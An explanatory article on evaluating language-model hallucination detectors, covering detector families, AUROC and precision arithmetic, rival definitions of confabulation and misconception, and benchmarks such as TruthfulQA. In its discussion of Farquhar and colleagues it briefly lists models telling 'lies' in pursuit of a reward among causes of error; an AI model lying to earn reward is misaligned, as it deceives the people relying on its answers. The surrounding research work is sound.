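# Evaluating hallucination detectors across benchmarks: separating fabrications from misconceptions

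## What does a hallucination detector do, and how is it scored?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of that text is hallucination, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines as content that reads fluently but is factually inaccurate or lacks support in external evidence. A hallucination detector scores a model's answer, with a higher score meaning the answer is more likely to be false or unsupported. An operator can then withhold high-scoring answers or send them to a person for checking.

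To test a detector, researchers collect a model's answers, determine which are false, and check whether the detector gave the false ones higher scores. The result depends heavily on which kinds of false answers the collection includes. A model may invent a detail, repeat a common misconception, or guess at something it never learned, and a detector that catches one of these errors can miss another.

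"False" and "unsupported" are also different faults. An output is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it is supported by a given document, such as an article to be summarised. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the album *1989*. Suppose the source document wrongly gives the title as "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful but false, while one that corrects it to "1989" is true but unsupported. A detector that compares summaries with the document would pass the first and flag the second. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks define hallucination, accordingly treats hallucination as a property of an output together with the available evidence, rather than of a model. Factuality is the concern from here on, so "false" means false of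 the world.

### One question through the pipeline

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets through a single pipeline. Their marking instructions include the sample question "Who is the richest person who didn't finish high school?" The question comes with a list of acceptable answers (Amancio Ortega, the founder of Zara, or a refusal to comment) and a list of known wrong ones (Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg). Software puts the question into the tested model's chat format and adds a general instruction to be helpful, accurate and honest. The model then generates an answer. If the model answers "Bill Gates", it is wrong because Gates finished high school and later dropped out of Harvard.

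The software also saves data that some detectors need: five more randomly sampled answers to the same question, the probability of each token, and the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes to produce each token.

A language model called the judge (here OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) then receives the question, both lists and the answer, and labels the answer "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention". The Gates answer matches a known wrong answer, so the judge labels it "hallucination". A reply that expresses uncertainty, such as "I don't know", counts as an abstention, and Li and colleagues leave abstentions out of the scoring.

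The detector receives the question, the answer and any by-products it needs, but not the label or the two lists, and returns a numerical score. Detectors that need training use labelled answers from a separate part of the same dataset, with 60% of the items used for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. A metric then compares the scores with the labels across all the test answers.

OpenHalDet uses live answers, which the tested model generates itself, while other benchmarks use supplied answers, written in advance. This affects by-products such as token probabilities, which for a supplied answer measure how likely the model would be to produce someone else's wording.

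### The families of detectors

The cheapest signal is the probability of the model's own words. At each step a model computes a probability for every possible next token, and perplexity condenses those of the chosen tokens into one number:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token) )

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and each token's probability takes into account everything before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a perplexity of 1.41. With probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, the perplexity is 3.03, so the detector gives the second answer the higher score. This method requires access to the probabilities but no further generation. Alansari and Luqman note that uncertainty measures in general can miss wrong answers in which the model has high confidence, and "Bill Gates" could easily be such an answer.

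Other detectors have the model answer the same question several times and give a higher score the more the samples disagree. SelfCheckGPT compares the main answer with each sample and needs only the text. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning before measuring their spread, and normally uses their probabilities as well. EigenScore compares the internal activations behind the samples. Detectors of this kind therefore exist for every level of access to the model, but repeated sampling takes time. When Li and colleagues profiled the detectors on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, one version of SelfCheckGPT took 441 seconds for up to 100 answers, while perplexity took 4.5 seconds.

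A detector can also ask the model how sure it is of its answer, which requires only text output. OpenHalDet prompts the model for a single number between 0 and 1, and the detector's score is one minus that number, or 0.5 if the reply contains no usable number. A variant called self-evaluation has the model grade its own answer as correct or incorrect and uses the probability of that verdict. This again requires token probabilities, although the verdict alone can be used instead.

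An entailment classifier, or natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither. If the premise is a source document, the classifier tests faithfulness. If the premise is another answer sampled from the same language model, the classifier tests agreement. One version of SelfCheckGPT tests agreement by averaging, for each sentence of the main answer, the probability of contradiction over the sampled answers. The highest average becomes the main answer's score. Neither use tests factuality directly, and Belikova and Rykov call consistency "only an indirect proxy for factual support". The classifier needs access only to the text.

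Some detectors check an answer against retrieved evidence about the world. A typical system splits the answer into separate claims, searches Wikipedia or the web for each one, and compares the claim with the passages it finds. Qi and colleagues describe FacTool, which does this with web searches, and Factcheck-GPT, which first filters out claims not worth searching for. A passage about Gates's schooling would show whether the Gates answer is correct. These systems need only the text of the answer and a collection to search, but Alansari and Luqman find them extremely sensitive to the quality of that collection.

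A judge can also serve as a detector, and all it needs from the tested model is text. It then has to assess the answer from its own training or from retrieved evidence, without the lists that made labelling easy. This is a very different task from marking with an answer key, even if the same model does both. Qi and colleagues warn that verification can become circular when a language model also supplies the evidence, since that model may hallucinate too.

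A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. Probes need more than other detectors do, because most require labelled answers to learn from as well as the activations. OpenHalDet's version of SAPLMA, one such probe, feeds activations from the model's last layer into a neural network with two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, and returns the probability that the answer is false.

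### What closed models rule out

Li and colleagues sort detectors into black-box (using only text), gray-box (using token probabilities) and white-box (using internal states). Belikova and Rykov count token probabilities as white-box, so it is safer to state which signal a detector uses than to rely on these labels.

Companies that sell access to a closed model do not release its activations, so researchers outside the company cannot probe the model itself. They can instead run the same text through an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and probe that one. Belikova and Rykov point out that this replaces the original model's signal with another model's, and ask researchers to report it as a substitute.

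It is less clear whether closed models return token probabilities. In September 2025, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* listed the request field for them as "ignored". For Google and OpenAI the evidence is weaker, since it comes from users' posts on the companies' forums. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer reports that these two models do not return token probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an OpenAI error message stating that reasoning models do not support them. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user reports getting them with reasoning switched off, but not when also requesting output in a fixed format. Providers can change such settings at any time. For a closed model, one can count on being able to use the text-only methods (agreement between samples, stated confidence,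 entailment, retrieval and judges), but perplexity requires token probabilities and so may not be available.

### AUROC, by hand

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. For a small set, you can calculate it by counting pairs. Suppose a detector gives three false answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the last being the Gates answer, and three correct answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (all six numbers are invented).

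| False answer | Against 0.6 | Against 0.3 | Against 0.1 | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | won | won | won | 3 |
| 0.7 | won | won | won | 3 |
| 0.2 (Gates) | lost | lost | won | 1 |

The false answer wins 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A tie would count as half a win. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

If the Gates answer is the only false one in the test set, it scores higher than just one of the three correct answers, and the AUROC falls to 0.33. A value below 0.5 means that correct answers tend to get higher scores than false ones, so anyone who relied on the detector would trust the wrong answers. This can happen by chance on a small test set. If it also happens on a large one, the scores do help distinguish false answers from correct ones, but in the wrong direction, and reversing them would raise the AUROC from 0.33 to 0.67.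 Reversing them is legitimate only if the user knows beforehand which way the scores run, and a user with unlabelled answers of mixed kinds doesn't know that.

In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues use the test set itself to decide whether a high score from each detector indicates a hallucination or a correct answer. No AUROC in their results tables is below 50%, though some test sets have as few as 33 answers and chance alone should have put a few weak detectors below that. The pipeline therefore appears to flip any score that ranks answers backwards. This is a weakness because a detector that reliably rates misconceptions as safe would be reported as mildly good.

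With that caveat, their figures roughly show the usual range. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average score over all datasets is 0.661 for text-only detectors, 0.665 for those that use token probabilities, and 0.659 for those that use internal states, so more access to the model did not help on average. Scores for the internal-state detectors vary widely, from 0.567 for a method called CCS to 0.755 for a probe called MIND. MIND had the advantage of training on labelled answers from the same datasets, which perplexity does not use. Sampling error can also be large. On the 154 test answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, perplexity scores 0.56 with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.64, which is compatible with chance.

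### Thresholds, and the share of false answers

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. Recall is the share of false answers that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that do. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three false answers (recall 67%) and one of the three correct ones (false-alarm rate 33%). Catching the Gates answer as well requires a threshold below 0.2, which also flags two of the three correct answers.

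Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform differently at the threshold an operator chooses. The toy detector ranks the six answers, from the highest score down, as false, false, correct, correct, false, correct. A second detector that ranks them false, correct, false, false, correct, correct also scores the false answer higher in 7 of 9 pairs. If the operator tolerates no false alarms, the first detector catches two false answers and the second catches one. If one false alarm is allowed, the first still catches two, but the second catches all three. Some papers therefore also report a figure at a fixed point, such as the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the false answers.

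Someone who has to read the flagged answers will care most about precision, the share of flagged answers that really are false. Precision depends heavily on how common false answers are in the first place. Take a detector with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and run it on 1,000 answers:

| False answers in 1,000 | False answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
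| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

Every row uses the same detector. Its precision is higher on a benchmark built with half its answers false than users would see with a model that errs one time in fifty, where six out of seven flags are false alarms. A precision figure is close to meaningless unless the share of false answers is reported with it.

Recall, the false-alarm rate and AUROC stay the same when only that share changes, but they do change with the kind of false answer. Without the Gates answer in the toy example, the same detector ranks all six remaining pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1.

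## How do fabrications, misconceptions and knowledge gaps differ?

To report a detector's results for each kind of error, researchers must classify each false answer, and they don't yet agree on how. According to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the University of Oxford research group OATML, the word "hallucination" has expanded to include "almost every kind of being wrong".

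Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five large conferences between 2021 and 2025. The word means a confident error in 32 of them, any factual error in 36, a departure from a source document in 19, and an inconsistency in 4. In a small survey of 24 first authors of such papers, 23 said one should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work did so.

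### Content, knowledge and stability

The labels in use mix three things about a false answer: its content, whether the model has the correct fact, and whether the model would give the same false answer on another sample or under another wording.

The terms "fabrication" and "misconception" describe an error's content. A fabrication contains invented specifics, such as a non-existent person or source. A misconception is a falsehood common in human writing, which the model tends to repeat. "Knowledge-gap error" describes the cause, which is that the model never learned the answer. In an error despite knowledge, the model answers incorrectly but gives the correct answer under another wording or setting.

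The table classifies one example of each type by all three questions. The lawyer's case comes from the OATML post, and the protein example comes from the paper the post accompanies, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The Greenland example comes from *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), short for "hallucinations along certainty and knowledge axes".

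| Error type | Example | What does the answer say? | Does the model have the correct fact? | Is the false answer stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | ChatGPT gives a lawyer a legal precedent that doesn't exist | Names an invented case | There may be no correct case to have | Unknown until someone asks again |
| Misconception error | "Bill Gates" as the richest person who didn't finish high school | Repeats a common falsehood | The answer alone doesn't show it | Usually |
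| Knowledge-gap error | LLaMA 2 Chat 70B on the function of the protein stard10 | Invents a function | Probably not | No: four printed answers, four functions |
| Error despite knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B names the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal | Names a real but wrong animal | Yes: it answers "polar bear" to the plain question | No: it appears when the prompt changes |

The types overlap. The stard10 answer is a fabrication that seems to come from a knowledge gap. However, one of the four answers mentions lipid metabolism, and the protein does transport lipids, so the model may know something about it. A model can also repeat a misconception whether or not it has learned the correct answer, since its training text may include both the claim about Gates and its correction.

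The three questions also need different evidence. Evaluators can check an answer's content against a reference work and its stability by rerunning the model, but they have to infer what the model knows from its behaviour or activations. Most of the problems described below come from that inference.

Classifying errors by content alone avoids guessing at what a model has learned. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists incorrect facts and fabricated entities as separate kinds of error and discusses causes in a different chapter. But the "incorrect facts" category still groups widespread falsehoods with any other wrong date or name.

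### Confabulation as an arbitrary answer

Farquhar and colleagues classify errors by how stable the answer is. They use "confabulations" for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of Sotorasib, a cancer drug, a model sometimes gives the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, even with identical instructions.

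Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from three other mechanisms whose outputs can look the same: consistent errors learned from false training data, "such as common misconceptions", "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. A misconception is therefore not a confabulation in their sense, and their detector is not meant to find it. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

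However, they did not use the definition to label answers in their experiments. They scored detectors on finding wrong answers of any kind, which they acknowledge include consistent errors learned from the training data. The labels therefore cannot be used to count how many of the wrong answers were arbitrary.

The paper also infers the cause of errors from the instability of answers. Its discussion section describes the errors that the method detects as "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge", but in the Sotorasib example the model sometimes gives the right answer. The model may have the fact and retrieve it unreliably, or it may be choosing at random between two plausible mutations. Variation between samples is consistent with either explanation.

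Later work has blurred these distinctions further. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on measuring uncertainty, defines "confabulation" as an arbitrary answer from a model that lacks the knowledge, and uses "fabrication" as a synonym. Either word then describes the answer's content, the model's knowledge and the answer's stability all at once, but a researcher who observes only one of these cannot infer the other two.

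### Confabulation as an error that no rewording corrects

Kim and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite set of errors, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They cite the clinical meaning of confabulation, in which a patient fills gaps in memory with false accounts, and classify errors by whether the model can produce the correct answer at all.

Their procedure is a re-elicitation test. Take a model, a question Q and its correct answer. Call the original prompt c₀, and let V(Q) be a finite set of other test conditions, each a combination of a paraphrase, an instruction and a decoding setting (the rule by which software picks each token). None of them may add a hint. In every condition c, the reply r(c) is correct, an expression of uncertainty, or a committed wrong answer. If the reply to the original prompt is correct, there is no hallucination. Otherwise the question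 gets exactly one label, with c ranging over c₀ and V(Q):

| Label | In words | Definition 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | At least one condition yields the correct answer | ∃c: correct(r(c)) = 1 |
| Expressed uncertainty | No condition yields the correct answer, but at least one yields a reply such as "I don't know" | ∀c: correct(r(c)) = 0, and ∃c: unc(r(c)) = 1 |
| Confabulation | Every condition yields a committed wrong answer | ∀c: correct(r(c)) = 0 and unc(r(c)) = 0 |

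Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark.

Because the model sometimes gets the Sotorasib question right, its error is a confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues and a semantic illusion for Kim and colleagues. If a model answers "Bill Gates" under every wording, Farquhar and colleagues do not count this error as a confabulation, but Kim and colleagues do. Under Definition 1, the label does not depend on whether the wrong answers agree with one another, so ten different inventions get the same label as ten repetitions of "Bill Gates".

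If the model replies "I don't know" to the original prompt and answers correctly under one rewording, Definition 1, read literally, makes this a semantic illusion and therefore a hallucination, although the model never asserted anything false. The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as "uncertain". The main text includes hedged answers such as "I am not sure but maybe", whereas the formal definitions in the appendix require an explicit refusal or a stated confidence of zero.

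### How many rewordings are enough?

Kim and colleagues applied the test to questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each question had 30 paraphrases, three instructions that asked for only the answer, and five decoding settings, for a total of 450 combinations. To test whether fewer paraphrases would be enough, they drew smaller sets from the 30 and compared the labels with those from all 30.

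At about ten paraphrases, agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The curves for Phi-3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B had a similar shape. The labels also held up fairly well across decoding settings. Llama's replies matched word for word only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using about ten paraphrases with little or no randomness in decoding, and including a plot to show that the labels have stabilized for one's own data.

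This is good evidence that the procedure is repeatable, but weaker evidence that the labels track knowledge, because the standard of comparison is the same test with more paraphrases. They also checked whether the paraphrases leak the answer, and found that on average, rewording a question barely changed the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. They add that only semantic illusions ever produced correct answers, but that is true by definition.

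Lucky guesses are a bigger worry, because one correct reply is enough for a question to count as a semantic illusion. The median share of correct replies among semantic illusions was 0.17 for Gemma and 0.13 for Llama, or about five and four of the 30 paraphrases. Suppose a model has narrowed the answer down to ten names and picks one at random for each paraphrase. It will pick the right name at least once in ten tries 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and at least once in 30 tries 96% of the time. The test would then count guessing as accessible knowledge. How often this happens in the data is unclear, but it should matter most for questions with few plausible answers.

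### What "I don't know" does to the labels

In a second version of the test, Kim and colleagues added one instruction to the other three: give the most likely answer, and say "I don't know" if uncertain. The shares below cover the questions the model got wrong on the original prompt.

| Label | Without the added instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Semantic illusion | 0.62 | 0.64 |
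| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Almost nine in ten confabulations disappear, although the models and questions are the same. This happens because Definition 1 excludes a question from the confabulation category if the model answers "I don't know" in any condition, even if it committed to a wrong answer in all the others. Two laboratories whose instructions differ by one line could therefore report a ninefold difference in confabulation for the same model.

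Confabulation and expressed uncertainty together make up the questions that the models never answer correctly. Allowing the models to express uncertainty hardly changed this total, which went from 0.38 to 0.36. It changed how the models failed but had little effect on whether they could answer.

Kim and colleagues call the confabulation rate an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, because further rewordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. But when models can answer "I don't know", most inaccessible knowledge is counted as expressed uncertainty, so the upper bound should be the sum of the confabulation and expressed uncertainty rates. Even this sum bounds only what they call behavioural access, which includes lucky guesses.

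Misconceptions may make up a larger share of the remaining 4% than of the original 36%, because a model might give up a guess more readily than a falsehood it learned from thousands of web pages. This is a conjecture, since the labels do not describe content.

### Knowledge crossed with certainty

Simhi and colleagues separate knowledge from certainty and get four cells:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
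|---|---|---|
| Model has the correct fact | Certainty Misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the correct fact | Uninformed Guess | Informed Hedging |

They asked the model each question six times, once with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) and five times with moderate random sampling. Each prompt gave three solved examples before the question, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. They labelled a fact as known if all six answers were correct and unknown if none were, and dropped the remaining 3% to 5% of questions. With three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 66% of TriviaQA questions were labelled known and about 30% unknown. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, about 32% were labelled known and 63% unknown. They manually checked 40 answers that the exact match had rejected and found one that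 was essentially correct.

To elicit errors despite knowledge, they change the prompts for the known questions. The new prompts include instructions to be truthful, personas, a story about two students sitting a hard test, and imitations of ordinary requests for help. The models then answer between 4% and 14% of the known questions incorrectly, depending on the model and prompt. The Arctic fox answer followed an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

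Kim and colleagues' re-elicitation test works in the opposite direction, starting with a wrong answer and looking for a wording that corrects it. Simhi and colleagues start with a correct answer and look for a wording that makes the model answer incorrectly. The two papers also set very different thresholds for knowledge. Llama's median rate of correct answers on Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions is 13%. If a question had that chance of a correct answer on each of HACK's six tries, independently, all six would fail about 43% of the time (0.87⁶), and the question would count as unknown. It would almost never count as known. Much of what Kim and colleagues call accessible knowledge would therefore be classed as missing knowledge in HACK or dropped from its data.

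Classifying an error as certain requires a measure of certainty and a threshold. Simhi and colleagues use three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers share a meaning. Using equal numbers of wrong and correct answers, they choose the threshold that minimises the total of wrong answers above it and correct answers below it. Between 9% and 43% of the errors despite knowledge counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. For the Mistral base model on Natural Questions, the share was 39.6% by first-token probability and 20.0% by semantic entropy, so an error's classification depends partly on the measure used.

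Kim and colleagues call a reply "confident" simply if it contains no admission of uncertainty, and none of these measures matches that definition. A model that states a different function for stard10 on every run, without hedging, is confident in their sense but has low certainty by semantic entropy.

### Does the knowledge label track knowledge?

Simhi and colleagues tested their knowledge label with steering, a way of changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. They averaged the activations for correct answers (F) and for wrong ones (H), and added a multiple of the difference to the activations E for a new question:

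E′ = E + α(F − H)

The edit acts on 48 of the model's attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, and the number α sets its strength. The edit supplies no facts about the particular question. The argument is therefore that if it corrects a wrong answer, the model must already have contained the fact.

Steering corrected up to 22% of the errors where knowledge was labeled present, and under 8% of those where it was labeled absent. The gap appears for all three models and all four kinds of prompt on TriviaQA. It is widest for Gemma with realistic prompts (21.2% versus 4.7%) and narrowest for Llama with the story about the students (13.4% versus 7.5%).

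That supports the label as a description of groups, but it doesn't show that the label is right for any one question, since steering failed to correct roughly four-fifths or more of the errors despite knowledge. Part of the gap may also arise because steering simply undoes the effect of a prompt. The errors despite knowledge exist only because a prompt disturbed a model that had answered correctly, while the errors from missing knowledge occurred under the plain prompt, where there was no disturbance to undo. A fairer comparison would include questions that the model gets wrong under the plain prompt and right under some other one, a group that includes semantic illusions.

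Misconceptions get little attention in this line of work. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of HACK, deliberately excluded errors in which the model is certain of a wrong answer and does not know the correct one, and left them to future work. HACK places these errors in its Uninformed Guess cell, which covers both "memorizing incorrect information" and confidently fabricating plausible content, so it groups misconceptions with fabrications by design. Simhi and colleagues then measured certainty only on errors the model made despite knowing the correct answer, and did not explore this cell.

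### Position in embedding space

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, sorts errors by their text, without reference to what the model knows or would answer on another try. A sentence encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, its embedding, which one can treat as a point on a sphere. Texts that share a subject and vocabulary lie close together. Around each question Marín imagines a "plausibility region", the points of all answers that share vocabulary, named entities and sentence structure with well-supported answers. Three types follow:

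- Type I, unfaithfulness: the answer lies closer to the question than to the source document it should draw on. This applies only if there is a document.
- Type II, confabulation: the answer lies outside the plausibility region. Marín's examples are invented institutions, redefined technical terms and fabricated mechanisms.
- Type III, factual error within the frame: the answer lies inside the region and is false. "Sydney" as the capital of Australia is an example, since it sits about where "Canberra" does.

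Here "confabulation" has another meaning, under which an invention counts only if its vocabulary strays from the subject. In one of Marín's own examples, a person answering from memory made up a flat 15% withdrawal tax for a type of American retirement account, and every term in the answer was financial. Marín calls this a confabulation when describing how people fill gaps in memory, but by the geometric definition it would probably be Type III. The boundary of the region is also imprecise, because the definition gives no numerical cut-off for "topically appropriate". Marín tests separately, by experiment, whether the geometry predicts what detectors can find.

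### Where a misconception and an invention land

The next table applies all four schemes to three errors. In each error, the model is wrong however the question is worded and never expresses uncertainty. It may answer "Bill Gates" every time, invent a new answer every time, or invent one answer and repeat it.

| Scheme | Misconception, same answer every time | Invention, different every time | Invention, same every time |
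|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Not a confabulation |
| Kim and colleagues | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Simhi and colleagues (HACK) | Uninformed Guess | Uninformed Guess or Informed Hedging, depending on the certainty measure | Uninformed Guess |
| Marín | Factual error within the frame | Confabulation if the vocabulary strays, otherwise factual error within the frame | Confabulation if the vocabulary strays, otherwise factual error within the frame |

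These placements follow from the definitions; the researchers did not label these answers themselves. No row reliably separates misconceptions from inventions. Farquhar and colleagues' definition comes closest, but it fails when a model repeats the same invention each time it is asked. Kim and colleagues put all three errors in one category, and HACK can do the same. A detector's result on "confabulations" or "uninformed guesses" may therefore describe misconceptions, inventions or a mix of both.

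The first column changes if the model also has the correct fact. Suppose the model answers correctly for one in ten rewordings of the question and answers "Bill Gates" for the rest. Kim and colleagues would now call the error a semantic illusion. In HACK, the error would still count as missing knowledge if the model failed all six tries at the plain question. It would count as Certainty Misalignment only if the model got all six tries right and then answered "Bill Gates" with high certainty under a changed prompt.

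### Does the same wrong answer come back?

Recording whether the wrong answers agree with each other would also help. This would take little extra work, because the re-elicitation test already produces the necessary replies. The suggestion is an inference from the definitions, not a finding of any of these studies.

For a question that Kim and colleagues would label a confabulation, one could group the ten replies by meaning and calculate what share of pairs agree. If nine replies are "Bill Gates" and one is "Mark Zuckerberg", 36 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 80%. If all ten replies differ, no pair agrees. High agreement suggests a misconception or some other learned falsehood, and low agreement suggests guessing.

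The nearest evidence comes from HACK, in which Simhi and colleagues compared the questions that a model gets wrong with high certainty under different prompts. For Mistral on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, an average of 40.6% of the distinct questions in two such sets appeared in both, compared with 13.6% for random sets of errors of the same size. Confident errors therefore do recur on the same questions. But the model makes these errors despite knowing the correct answer, and the comparison doesn't show whether it repeated the same wrong answer.

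The proposal fails when a model guesses consistently. Asked for the birthplace of an obscure French painter, a model might answer "Paris" every time because many French painters were born there. The agreement is 100%, even though the model never learned the fact and there is no common falsehood about this painter. Greedy decoding makes the problem worse because the same wording always produces the same reply, so only rewording the question can expose a guess. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten samples with full randomness, which gives a guess more chance to vary, but a strong default such as "Paris" would still recur.

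A misconception can also look unstable. Gates and Zuckerberg are both on the list of known wrong answers to the high-school question, and a model that alternated evenly between them would score only 44%. Software can also group answers incorrectly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, their software treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different meanings, although both were correct answers to when a television service launched.

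Agreement between replies therefore measures stability and can't replace a check of the answer's content. Showing that a recurring answer is a misconception requires comparing it with falsehoods that people are known to believe. The sources used by Kim et al. and Simhi et al. (TriviaQA, SimpleQA and Natural Questions) provide correct answers but no list of common wrong ones.

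## Which benchmarks tell these errors apart?

TruthfulQA lists common wrong answers next to the correct ones. But like TriviaQA and SimpleQA, it is a set of questions for testing language models, so researchers must collect and label a model's answers before they can use it to test a detector.

Other benchmarks come with labelled answers, which saves work but limits the evaluation to errors the builders collected or made. Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by the origin of their errors. They call errors natural if a model made them during an ordinary task, semi-natural if the builders arranged conditions that provoke errors, and synthetic if the builders created them directly, for instance by editing a correct answer.

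A benchmark can separate fabrications, misconceptions and knowledge gaps if all its questions are designed to elicit the same kind of error, or if people label the type of each false answer, but most benchmarks do neither.

### Common falsehoods: TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Each question has a set of true reference answers, a set of false ones, and a source.

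TruthfulQA targets what Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that are likely given the model's training text. They tested their first questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more, without testing them on the model.

A model could also fail such questions because of their odd wording, so TruthfulQA includes two checks. The first changes one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia or common sense. Larger models did better on these edited questions, although they did worse on the originals. The second paraphrases the original questions, and scores barely changed. Both results suggest that misconceptions caused most of the errors, but neither check can classify a single answer. For example, when asked about smashing a mirror, a smaller GPT-3 model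 replied that it "will shatter into a million pieces", an exaggeration unrelated to the superstition about bad luck. Researchers should therefore check that a generated answer matches one of the false references before counting it as a misconception error.

The scoring rule causes another problem for detector tests. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it makes no false claim, so "No comment" and "I don't know" are truthful. At its best, GPT-3 answered 58% of questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. Almost two-thirds of its truthful answers were therefore uninformative. With these labels, a detector could score well just by separating evasive replies from assertions.

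TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which pairs one correct answer with several incorrect ones. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy on it without seeing the question. In response, the TruthfulQA team released a two-choice version, described in the LessWrong post *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*. They picked each incorrect answer by hand to express the misconception, and matched its length and format to the correct answer where they could. Some surface cues remain, according to *judging by the cover*. The two-choice version gives detectors 817 pairs of answers to classify, and the false answer in each pair is a misconception by design. But the tested model did not write that answer and might never have given it.

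### How many errors are left to detect?

Better models make fewer errors, which leaves fewer examples for testing a detector. In 2021, a human participant with internet access gave 94% truthful answers on a sample of TruthfulQA, far ahead of GPT-3. In the LessWrong post, the TruthfulQA team thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on the two-choice version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was the strongest in their comparison, so the post gives no error rate for the frontier models of 2026.

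Suppose a current model gets 5% of the benchmark's 817 questions wrong, or about 41. A test set with 20% of the items, as in OpenHalDet, would contain about 163 answers, of which 8 would be false. By a standard approximation for sampling error, a detector with an AUROC of 0.70 on that test set would have a 95% interval from about 0.49 to 0.91. Using all 817 answers would narrow the interval to between 0.61 and 0.79, but only detectors that need no training on the same data can be tested this way.

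At such a low error rate, mistakes in the answer key also matter. Lin and colleagues showed an outside researcher 100 questions, each with one true and one false reference answer, and the researcher disagreed with the key on 7%. They suspect that some of these disagreements were the researcher's own mistakes. Still, if a model's error rate is also about 7%, some of its answers marked false may be correct.

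The remaining errors may also be unusual. TruthfulQA notes that developers may use its questions, or others inspired by them, to train truthful assistants. Such a model could have learned the right answer about mirrors while keeping misconceptions that the benchmark doesn't cover. Anyone testing a detector on a recent model should therefore report how many false answers the test included, and new questions about common falsehoods would be more informative than the original 817.

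### Things that do not exist: HalluLens

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. A misconception that a model learned from its training data is therefore not a hallucination, and the paper treats TruthfulQA as primarily a test of factuality.

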